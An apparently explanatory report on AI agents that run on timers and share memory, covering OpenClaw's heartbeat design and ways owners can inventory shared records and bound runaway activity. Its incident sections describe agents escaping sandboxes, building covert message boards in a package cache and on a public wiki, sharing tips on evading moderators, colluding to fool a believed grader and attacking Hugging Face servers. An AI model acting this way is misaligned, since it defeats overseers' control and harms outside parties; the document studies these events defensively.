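# AI agents that wake on a schedule and share a memory: the risks of running them without human review

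## How agents run on a timer and share a memory

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer. The model itself only reads and produces text. When its output includes a tool request, such as opening a file, searching the web or sending a message, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final reply. In the familiar case, a person types the request that starts the loop and reads the reply.

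Some agents start on a timer, without anybody typing anything. They read notes left by earlier runs, do some work, leave notes of their own and stop. Several agents may share the same notes. An agent that had a timer but no notes would start from nothing each time, and one that had notes but no timer would wait for its owner to start it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if information stored earlier shapes what it does now, whether or not it runs every second. The survey uses this definition because stored information changes what a safety check has to cover. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, the check can be limited to the current task, its prompt and its tool calls. If its notes persist, something it wrote in March can affect what it does in June, and checking the June prompt will not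 fix the note.

### One wake-up, step by step

OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents on one's own computer, is a convenient example because its manual is public and researchers have analyzed one version in detail. A wake-up is one activation of an agent, from start to stop. Most wake-ups in OpenClaw come from a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals with a standing list of things to check. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, according to the manual page *Heartbeat*.

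When the timer fires, ordinary code runs a few checks before any model runs. It postpones the wake-up if the agent is busy. If the owner has set allowed hours, it skips any wake-up outside them. It also skips the wake-up if the checklist file exists but is blank. If the file is missing, the wake-up goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

Next the program assembles the text it will send to the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, list the files that OpenClaw loads at the start of a session: standing instructions, a persona, facts about the owner, notes on the available tools, the agent's name and details, its long-term notes and the heartbeat checklist. All are plain text files in a folder, and in the January 2026 version they tested, the agent could edit them with its file tools.

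The program then sends the model a short prompt with instructions to read the checklist, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and answer with a fixed all-clear phrase if nothing needs attention. The prompt is sent as a user message, so a timed run looks to the model much like an ordinary request, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

The model then works through the list, one tool call at a time. It may read the inbox, check the calendar, or open a web page. By default, the program aborts a half-hourly heartbeat after ten minutes. During the run, the agent may also write an entry, which is any text that remains after the run ends, such as a line in its notes or a post on a page that other agents visit.

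The run ends with a reply. If the reply is the all-clear phrase with at most 300 other characters, the program drops it and the owner sees nothing. Any other reply counts as an alert. The default in the July 2026 manual was to send alerts to no outside channel, while the default in OpenClaw's apparently newer text is to send them to the owner as a direct message.

The agent then sleeps until its next wake-up. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that hosts agents for developers, shuts an agent down after roughly two minutes of idleness, according to its guide *Long-running agents*. The agent's database and stored schedules survive the shutdown, but variables in working memory and half-finished web requests do not.

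### Timers and events

A heartbeat runs at approximate times and bundles several small checks. OpenClaw has a separate scheduler for work that must happen at a set time, such as a report at nine in the morning. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, a scheduled job can run in a fresh session and always leaves a task record, while a heartbeat runs inside the agent's main conversation and never leaves one. If something goes wrong overnight, an owner who lists the night's tasks will find the scheduled jobs but none of the heartbeats. The newer revision turns the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job that the owner can edit or delete, which may close this gap.

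Agents can also wake in response to an event, such as a new entry. This kind of wake-up is called an event trigger. On Cloudflare's platform, an agent can wake when it receives an email, a web request or a call from another agent, or when a person opens its dashboard. OpenClaw also lets an outside service start an agent through a web address.

The owner chooses how often heartbeats occur, but event-triggered runs happen as often as the events do. An outsider can start a run by sending an email if email is a trigger, and agents can start one another if their entries in the shared memory are triggers.

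Whatever started it, a wake-up that no person started and no person watches is an unattended run.

### Session context and long-term memory

During a run, the model works from its session context: the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of tool calls and any files the program has loaded. Every model has a maximum context length, measured in tokens (fragments of words). A session can last across many wake-ups, so the context grows.

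According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, when a session nears the limit, the program summarises older turns, saves the summary in the transcript (the log of the agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs), and keeps recent messages word for word. The session then continues with the summary in place of the older turns.

Ding and colleagues warn that a summary can omit the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, yet still do well on tests of general recall. For example, it may keep the fact that a customer wants a refund but drop the order number. OpenClaw's developers try to limit this loss by adding a silent turn just before compaction, in which the program prompts the agent to save anything important to disk.

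An agent's long-term memory consists of notes saved outside the model, which later sessions can load or search. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state". OpenClaw loads a short file of lasting facts and decisions at the start of every session. It keeps the raw detail in dated daily notes. Today's and yesterday's notes load when the owner starts a new session, and the agent has to search for the rest. If the file of lasting facts exceeds its size limit, the program leaves the file whole on disk but shortens the copy that the model receives. A person who opens the file to check what the agent remembers may therefore read text that the model did not receive.

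A background job that the developers call dreaming moves notes from the daily files to the lasting file. According to OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, fixed code first scores each candidate note on measures such as how often searches have returned it, and discards any that came from an untrusted source. A model then merges the remaining notes into the lasting file. Dreaming runs on its own schedule, so memory upkeep is also unattended.

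OpenClaw's rules for what enters long-term memory have changed quickly. In the January version that Zhang and colleagues tested, material that an agent read during a heartbeat could end up there. By July 2026, OpenClaw had barred the output of heartbeat sessions from being promoted to the long-term memory file. Findings about one version therefore need to be checked before they are applied to the next.

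Owners also choose whether a heartbeat sees the whole conversation or starts in a fresh session, which affects how much they pay. OpenClaw's developers estimate that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with full history and about 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 wake-ups a day, one agent would use 4.8 million tokens with full history or 96,000 to 240,000 with fresh sessions. Fresh sessions also keep background reading out of the owner's conversation, but they make the agent depend more heavily on its stored notes, because nothing else connects one run to the next.

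### From private memory to a shared record

The notes described so far belong to one agent, so if they are wrong or out of date, they first affect that agent. A shared record is any place where one agent can write and another can read, even if nobody set it up for that purpose. It could be a common notebook, or a code repository or mailbox that both agents can open. An error in a shared record reaches every agent that reads it.

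In a hypothetical group of 12 agents that share a notebook, each agent wakes every 30 minutes, OpenClaw's default interval, and writes two entries each time. Each agent wakes 48 times a day, so the group wakes 576 times and writes 1,152 entries. If each agent reads every new entry when it wakes, it reads 22 entries from the other eleven agents each time, which adds up to 12,672 readings a day across the group. If the timers are evenly spaced, an agent wakes every two and a half minutes, day and night. None of this requires a person to do anything after the first day.

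### Why people build such systems

The most common reason to run an agent on a timer is that its work involves waiting. In Cloudflare's example, an agent that manages a software project checks deadlines every morning and progress every half hour. A test run takes twenty minutes and a design review takes a day. With a timer, nobody has to pay for an idle computer or watch over it during these waits. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 need to be running at any moment.

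Memory gives an agent continuity from one run to the next. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its notes can avoid repeating work, fit itself to a particular user or codebase, and adapt over time without the model being retrained. The reason to have several agents is to divide the work. In Cloudflare's example, the project manager hands research to a separate agent, which has its own stored data and sends back its findings. Agents can also coordinate more loosely through a shared record, since they don't need to be awake at the same time to use it.

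Shared memory of this kind dates back at least to the 1970s, when the speech-understanding program Hearsay-II used a "blackboard", a common store of data that several specialist programs monitored. Each specialist added a partial solution when the data on the board met its conditions, much as an event trigger works today. A blackboard session ended with a solution, but agents that share a notebook and wake every 30 minutes keep running unless someone builds in a stopping point.

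Later research programs such as Soar and ACT-R, which modelled human cognition, stored facts separately from learned procedures and set explicit rules for both. Ding and colleagues argue that today's agents use the same terms but don't enforce such rules, so nothing stops an agent from making a tool call based on an expired permission.

OpenClaw's developers credit two parts of their design to Generative Agents, a 2023 project that gave language-model agents a memory of their own. The first is ranking notes by recency, importance and relevance. OpenClaw halves the recency weight every 30 days, so a two-month-old note counts a quarter as much as a new one, other things being equal. The second is having the model write general conclusions that cite the notes behind them.

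The developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. It was previously called WhatsApp Relay, then Clawdbot, then Moltbot. According to the news article *Agents Unleashed*, the program drew 2 million visitors within days of a mention on a technology forum in late January 2026, and hobbyists bought up Mac Minis to run their agents around the clock. People used it to manage calendars, sort email and monitor coding sessions.

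In the same weeks, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where agents do the posting. It has topic communities, moderators and votes, and agents use it through a programming interface. It serves as a very large shared memory that strangers' agents write to. Ma (2026), in *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*, quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who counted 150,000 agents on 30 January and called the site a "global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad". Within the week, the number of accounts had passed a million. Both figures count accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many agents kept coming back. Ma also cautions that people may have written or prompted some of the most sensational posts.

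Timers and lasting memory are now ordinary product features. Nous Research, an AI company, offers both in its Hermes agent. Its *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring instruction that runs inside the current conversation whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed, while separately scheduled jobs each get a fresh session. The examples in its *Automation Templates* include a weekly scan for code changes that need new documentation, and a review that starts automatically when somebody proposes a change on GitHub and posts its verdict there as a comment. Cloudflare offers scheduling and a database for each agent to developers who want to build their own. The coding assistants Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, also keep memory files, which OpenClaw can import.

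### What "without human review" means

A person could look at the work of such a group at three points.

The earliest point at which a person can review an agent's work is before it acts. The agent proposes to send the email or change the code, then waits for approval. Cloudflare recommends that an agent write a plan first, partly because this gives a person something to approve. The program running the agent has to enforce the wait, because a line in the agent's notes saying that payments need the owner's consent cannot block a payment by itself. OpenClaw's developers tell owners to use the approval settings for hard limits because memory "does not enforce policy".

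A person could also review a new note before other agents can read it. OpenClaw filters what moves from the daily notes into the lasting file. The filter may be a good one, but code and a model run it, and no person has to approve what passes. The daily notes can be searched without going through the filter.

The last chance for human review comes afterwards, when a person can read the transcripts or the memory entries. OpenClaw writes a summary of each change to the long-term memory file for human readers and keeps the earlier version. A log counts as review only if someone reads it. OpenClaw's chat history hides heartbeat prompts and bare all-clear replies even where the transcript keeps them, and Zhang and colleagues observe that users may never open the transcript. Alerts do not count as review either, because the model determines what they include.

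A group of agents runs without human review if no person routinely looks at any of these points. Many real arrangements will have review at some points but not others. The owner of the 12 agents might approve every outgoing email but never open the notebook. A false entry can then shape a hundred drafts before the owner notices an odd one and stops it. The owner would eventually catch the entry by reading the notebook afterwards, but the other eleven agents all wake within 30 minutes of its being written, so they may all have read it by then.

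## Finding every record the agents share

The owner of the 12 agents at least knew the notebook existed. Nobody can review or clear a shared record without knowing about it, so anyone who runs a group of agents needs a complete list of these records. Two incidents in 2026, both involving agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show why a list of only the official memory files leaves some out.

### A package store that became a message board

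OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. The agents still need to install software, and in spring 2026 they got it from Artifactory, a program that fetches packages from outside and keeps copies for later requests. Many sandboxes used the same store and login, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

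Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory, the agents' package store, is not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. By their description, the package store was a shared record from the start, because any agent could come across what another had added.

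On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible as set, but the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a stray file in the store.

Four days later, an agent in another training run needed a protein database it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and wrote a note to the store asking whoever found it to upload it. On 13 May, other agents probing the store began to find such notes and write their own. The login OpenAI had given them for installing packages let them do this without breaking into anything.

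By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. The board stayed in use, and on 26 June agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the store. Over the next week, they used the board to share commands, results and login details.

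A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June because something in the research environment was scanning for open network connections. The staff who responded traced the scanning to the cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, so it continued.

The agents then used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that the agents had taken control of the store, so the responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, limited the kinds of request agents could make, and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the old messages. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting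 and responding to incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. An internal team had seen it about six weeks earlier, and responders had identified it on 27 June.

Tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents built a new board in the fresh store, this time writing their messages as folder names instead of file contents. They also escaped their isolation by exploiting unknown flaws in the store. They used login details left exposed online to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

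Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI responded to a new alert on 19 July, connected its own agents to the break-in on 20 July, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. That was 55 days after the internal team's observation and 23 days after the decision to let the test continue.

The responders may have seen the message board as one more trick in a test meant to provoke tricks, which would help explain their decision of 27 June. The alert was about network scanning, and they explained the scanning correctly. Even stopping the test would not have dealt with the board, because agents from many runs could read it. Apparently nobody was responsible for the store as a record, though someone needed to be.

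The dates in May and early June come from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read came from 7 July or later. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes critics who considered these terms too narrow for an independent inquiry. OpenAI concedes in its report that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

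### How the second board grew

The agent that started the main July board was supposed to exploit a flaw, but had concluded that this could not work. It had also noticed that it could create folders in the store's cache and that many other agents were using it. It created a folder whose name was a request for ideas.

Other agents found the folder and answered in the same way. They began their folder names with "zz", probably because the tool that listed the cache sorted names in reverse alphabetical order, which put these at the top. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953.

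By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most never used the board, but enough did to keep several projects going at once.

Some agents had started another board about five hours before the main one appeared, by requesting web pages with invented names that the store then kept. The founder of the main board did not know about it. Wijk and colleagues also found messages in a second part of the cache and in the property fields that describe stored items. Some agents passed files to one another outside Artifactory, including through data sets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unapproved communication within Artifactory, a figure that Wijk and colleagues find plausible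 but did not check carefully.

After the July clean-up, an agent could no longer do everything it had done before, but the minimal permissions needed for installing packages still let it create a folder, and a folder name is long enough to hold a sentence. "The package store" would therefore have been too coarse an item for a list of shared records.

### How agents took on one another's goals

Most of the agents that looked for help had been given a task that was impossible to solve as instructed, which the next section discusses. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve secret text as proof. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to generate the secret text without breaking into anything.

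The agents did not use the text because they believed that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had obtained it the wrong way. They got this idea from the paper that describes the test. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so according to Wijk and colleagues the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the text. Instead, they shared the false belief on the board, and hundreds of them worked for days on ways to fool the imagined check. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because the agents hoped to find clues there about how the scoring worked.

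One hand-over shows how a goal moved from one agent to another. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder posted a file of findings and unfinished projects and also passed on the mistaken claim about strict scoring. The new agent then took over the research and started handing out work.

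This coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate were about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly half. Even a sixth would mean that one agent that no person had put in charge was directing a large part of the group.

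Some assignments went against the interests of the agent that received them. The coordinator told certain long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and urge them to try experiments that might ruin the recruits' own tasks. In one kind of experiment, an agent about to finish would leave behind a small script that would post a message to the board if the scoring program later touched a certain file. The agent would have stopped by then and could gain nothing from the result. Several agents did it anyway, and one described it in its reasoning as altruistic.

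Not every agent went along with every plan. The agent that first proposed these scripts had one ready, then deleted it minutes before submitting its work. It had no objection to the cheating, but it had calculated that the script was more likely to spoil its own result than to teach the others anything. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, and joined because they thought it would help their peers.

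Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have followed requests in folder names because they treated requests on the board as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings. OpenAI's own review also found that agents had, in rare cases, used improvised channels during training, and that the training process had then rewarded the behaviour. The model behind most of the July activity had also trained during the weeks when the first board was open, and erasing the messages on 6 July did not change what it had already learned.

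A more general reason is that the owner's request and a stranger's note both end up in the session context, and the model has to infer which one to follow. By 11 July, an agent's original task was therefore a poor guide to what it was doing. A reviewer who read only the 700 task descriptions would have found nothing about Hugging Face's servers.

### A wiki that belonged to someone else

The second incident took place on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, agents began to use it as a message board. They appear to have been working on timed web research tasks, and they left one another answers, along with tips for getting around restrictions and avoiding notice.

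*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents started posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, after making test edits on a different wiki on 11 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and removed what looked like spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June, they had worked out that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

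These agents had permission to read the web. Willison thinks OpenAI's filter allowed only the kind of request that normally fetches a page, because OpenAI assumed such a request could not change anything. But the wiki's old software also accepted edits through these requests. This matters when listing shared records because an agent with "read-only" access may still be able to write to some sites.

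Published counts of the posts differ. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits in their Reuters article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Both higher figures are compatible with "more than 15,000", and the counts may cover slightly different things. The number of names may also differ from the number of agents, because the agents chose their own names and could change them.

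Outsiders made the incident public. After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three colleagues searched the internet for traces of AI agents. They asked a language model which kinds of software could be written to through ordinary page requests. Its list included early wikis, which led them to DseWiki in late August. They published their findings on 4 September, about three months after the moderator had first cleaned up the pages. The moderator had no way of knowing what was producing the posts.

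The link to OpenAI at first rested on circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had suggestive names, such as "OpenAIResearcher". In the server logs, much of the activity appeared to come from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the episode, and Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI. The names are weak evidence because anyone can choose one, and so is the use of Azure, because many companies use it. The abrupt stop after the visits is harder to explain another way.

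OpenAI largely settled the question on 5 September, when it published a statement about an incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints the statement in full. OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to unintended behaviour it had already described in its research publications. It also said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases, and promised to publish a framework within weeks.

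OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had found out. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials had known for weeks and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that the researchers dated the discovery earlier, to June, based on the visits from OpenAI addresses. The company had not answered questions about what it knew or why it had waited when Reuters published *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

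The researchers also think the model on the wiki was different from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, two sets of agents built message boards in the same months without copying each other. That makes the package store less likely to have been a one-off, although both sets came from the same company and may have shared parts of their training.

After the first report, Von Arx's group added ten more websites to its findings. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are a handful of posts, much of the material lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company. Still, the finds suggest that agents are active on more sites than anyone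 has listed so far.

People who had nothing to do with the agents had to clean up after them. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that DseWiki's operator had spent hours on the clean-up and that OpenAI had not been in touch.

### The accidental blackboard

An unplanned record can also be harmless. OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found that agents often first wrote notes into shared infrastructure as a memory aid for themselves or to test how a system worked. Other agents came across the notes and sometimes inferred that they could use the same place to collaborate. The result is a blackboard that nobody designed, which works like the common data store of Hearsay-II.

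In a hypothetical small firm, one agent matches payments to invoices every night, and another sends payment reminders every morning. The first agent saves a list of the invoices it could not match, so that it can start there the next night. The second finds the list while searching their shared folder and leaves those customers out of its reminders. Nobody asked the agents to work together, but the outcome is sensible, because a customer who has already paid does not get a reminder.

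The arrangement works as long as the list is accurate. If the first agent stops removing invoices after matching them, the list will grow, and more and more customers who owe money will get no reminder. The owner will look for the fault in the agent that sends reminders, whose instructions have not changed and do not mention a list. An owner who knew about the list could keep it and limit how long an invoice stays on it.

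### What carries over to agents on a timer

OpenAI's staff launched the July agents in large batches from 7 July, with further groups on 10 and 11 July, rather than having them wake on a heartbeat. Many ran side by side for days. The wiki agents also seem to have been in training or testing. The July agents ran without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, which OpenAI says would have caught the activity. An owner therefore can't use these incidents to estimate how likely 12 office agents on half-hourly timers are to start a message board.

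The record outlived each run, which matters just as much for agents that wake on a schedule. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, but their messages stayed. Later agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that earlier agents had invented on 13 July. On 19 July, agents based on another OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier runs had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access without repeating the work that had produced the keys.

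When agents wake on a schedule, each new run is another chance for one of them to find what an earlier run left behind. In the group of 12 agents that each wake 48 times a day, the other eleven have 528 chances a day to find a note that one agent leaves. If the note is in an obscure folder and each wake-up has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of looking there, the probability that another agent finds it is about 41% within a day and over 97% within a week. The real chance per wake-up is unknown and will vary by location. The calculation shows only that an obscure location offers little protection when agents keep waking up.

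### Making the list

The list should start from what the agents can do, because the system's design documents will name only the intended records. For each tool and login, the owner can ask what a run could change with it that another run could later see. The places that agents used in the two incidents indicate roughly how detailed the answers need to be.

| Place | Intended use | What agents used it for |
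|---|---|---|
| Files in the package store | Installing software | Notes asking for files and information |
| Folder names in the store's cache | Keeping copies of packages in order | The main July message board |
| Property fields of stored items | Describing packages | Further messages |
| Names of requested web pages, kept by the cache | Avoiding repeat downloads | The first July message board |
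| Data sets on Hugging Face | Publishing data | Passing files between agents |
| Pages of DseWiki | Notes by and for programmers | Answers to tasks and tips on avoiding detection |

For the group of 12, the list would include the notebook, the code repository, the drafts folder of the shared mailbox, descriptions of calendar events, temporary files on the computer and any log that agents can open. Nobody can list every web page that accepts edits, but the owner can limit which sites the agents may reach and then check each permitted site for ways to write to it, including comment boxes and search pages that display recent searches.

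The owner can then test the list by planting a harmless marker in one run and looking for it from another. A suitable marker is a string of 12 random letters and digits, which is long enough to rule out a match by chance. It should contain no instruction and no real data, so that an agent that comes across it has nothing to act on. The test goes as follows:

1. Start a run of one agent and have it write a different marker in each place on the list, using only the tools and logins that it has in normal work.
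2. Wait until the run has ended.
3. Start a run of another agent in a fresh session. Before it searches for anything, check whether any marker is already in its session context.
4. Have the second agent search each place for the markers. Then repeat the search with ordinary code that uses the second agent's login, since a model may overlook something that it has the right to read.
5. Restart or clear the system in the usual way and search again.

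If a marker is already in the session context at step 3, the program automatically loads the place where it was written, so the second agent will receive everything written there at each fresh start. These places deserve attention first. A marker that turns up only in a search still shows that the agents share a record, but less directly. If a marker is still there after step 5, the usual clean-up does not empty that place.

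A missing marker is weaker evidence. The second agent may have searched badly, or the first may have failed to write the marker, so it helps to check the first run's transcript to confirm that the marker was written. The test also covers only the places someone thought of. A marker in a file's contents would not have exposed the folder-name route of 8 July, but a marker in a folder's name might have exposed it before the tests resumed. The test needs repeating for each kind of field, and again whenever the agents get a new tool or the software changes.

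To find places missing from the list, the owner can search for text the agents have already written. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, one of the volunteers in Axios' report, gave his own agent the data from DseWiki and had it search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases the wiki agents had used. An owner can do the same internally by taking unusual phrases from recent transcripts and searching for them in every store the agents can reach. A folder that is growing quickly without a known reason is also worth checking, because in the outage of 4 July the amount of activity was what first forced OpenAI to take the store offline.

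Nobody should plant markers on someone else's website, since this would repeat on a small scale what the agents did to DseWiki. If an agent can reach such a site, the agent's owner can run the test on a private copy of the same software.

Finally, each place on the list needs a named owner who can read it, decide who may write to it and how long entries stay, and stop the runs that use it. The right to stop runs is essential. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew about the message board, but they treated it as a feature of one test and left it open. A named owner of the package store would at least have been the obvious person to tell. For a public website, the agents' owner should also decide who will contact the site's operator if an agent writes there. If nobody will take responsibility for a place, the agents should lose write access to it.

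## Setting when agents wake and when they stop

The owner of a shared record may have the right to stop the runs that use it, but someone first has to notice that the runs should have ended. A runaway is activity that continues or grows after its purpose has gone because nothing in the system ends it. It can start in four ways: nobody marks a standing task as done, agents wake one another, an agent keeps retrying a task that has no solution, or an agent reloads its instructions from a page someone else controls. A limit that stops one of these may not stop another.

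### Standing tasks that nobody ends

A timer on its own produces a constant, predictable load. The 12 agents in the earlier example wake 576 times a day whether or not there is anything to do, and no wake-up causes another. With full conversation history, at about 100,000 tokens a heartbeat, the group would use 57.6 million tokens a day even when there was no work.

A scheduled task can easily keep running after it is no longer needed, as in Cloudflare's sample code for its project manager. Each time the agent starts, it sets up its daily and half-hourly checks. After the last step of the plan, the code marks the project as complete but does not cancel either check. Unless the developer adds a condition to the checks themselves, the agent will check the progress of a finished project 48 times a day.

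Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with live agents in *Agents of Chaos*. In February 2026, they ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks on separate virtual machines. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, access to a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and also tried to make them misbehave.

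One instruction was to check email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept answering the same emails because the instruction didn't define when an email needed no further reply. The researchers had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, and later restricted it to unread emails. They took several days to get this instruction right.

A researcher then tried to trap an agent called Ash in a loop. The researcher first asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into its heartbeat checklist and also watch that file for changes, so every check would change the file it was watching. Ash started two background scripts that looped endlessly, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete.

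The researcher asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly listed wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to shut down later, but it left its own two scripts running and offered to build a larger version. Scripts like these run outside the agent, without waking it or using a model, so an owner who counts wake-ups or tokens will not see them.

### When agents wake one another

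Event triggers can make activity grow. Let R be the average number of further wake-ups that one wake-up causes. One start leads on average to R wake-ups in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the total, including the start itself, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

One start leads to 2 wake-ups in total at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. If R is above 1, each round is larger on average than the one before, and the sum has no limit. Epidemiologists use the same quantity, the reproduction number, to judge whether an outbreak will spread.

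Suppose the 12 agents wake whenever a new entry appears in the notebook, instead of on timers. Each entry wakes the other 11 agents, and each writes a reply with probability p. One wake-up therefore causes 11p further wake-ups on average, so R = 11p. R is the same if we count entries instead of wake-ups.

| Chance that a woken agent replies | R | Average number of entries, including the first | Average number of wake-ups |
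|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.22 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.55 | 2.2 | 24 |
| 8% | 0.88 | 8.3 | 92 |
| 9% | 0.99 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 1.10 | grows | grows |

The threshold for p is one in eleven, or about 9.1%. Just below it, going from 8% to 9% multiplies the traffic by twelve. Nobody sets p directly, since it depends on the model, the instructions and what the entries are about. A new model version could shift it, and so could a harmless-looking instruction to acknowledge messages from colleagues. Adding agents also raises R. At a 5% chance of replying, 12 agents are well below the threshold, but 24 agents would have an R of 23 × 0.05 = 1.15.

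A short trial may not reveal the problem. Even at 10%, an exchange often ends early because no agent happens to answer the first few entries. If the agents reply independently, about 81% of exchanges will die out and the other 19% will keep growing. An owner who tried five exchanges would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing all five die out.

The growth has a limit, because 12 agents can only run so often. If each run takes two minutes and the agents never pause, they will wake 8,640 times a day in total, 15 times as often as with half-hourly timers. Growth is also slower than the formula predicts if the program combines several new entries into one wake-up, which is a good reason to have it do so.

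An owner can estimate R from a log that records what started each wake-up. As long as activity is steady, R is roughly the share of wake-ups that other agents caused. If the group wakes 1,000 times in a day and other agents' entries caused 400 of those wake-ups, R is about 0.4. If R rose from 0.4 to 0.7 over a few weeks, the owner would have a warning while the total number of wake-ups was still manageable.

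Timers can also increase the number of wake-ups if agents can create them. A recurring job with no end date keeps causing wake-ups indefinitely, even if agents rarely set one up. In the group of 12, twelve forgotten half-hourly jobs would double the daily load.

### How long a real exchange lasted

Shapira and colleagues tested the smallest possible group by asking Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. Each message then gets exactly one reply, so R is 1 and the exchange should continue without growing. The agents kept this up for about an hour on 8 February and, without being asked, designed a protocol for coordinating agents and saved it as a reusable skill. They then cancelled the scheduled jobs that kept the relay going. Flux had also set up a background job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

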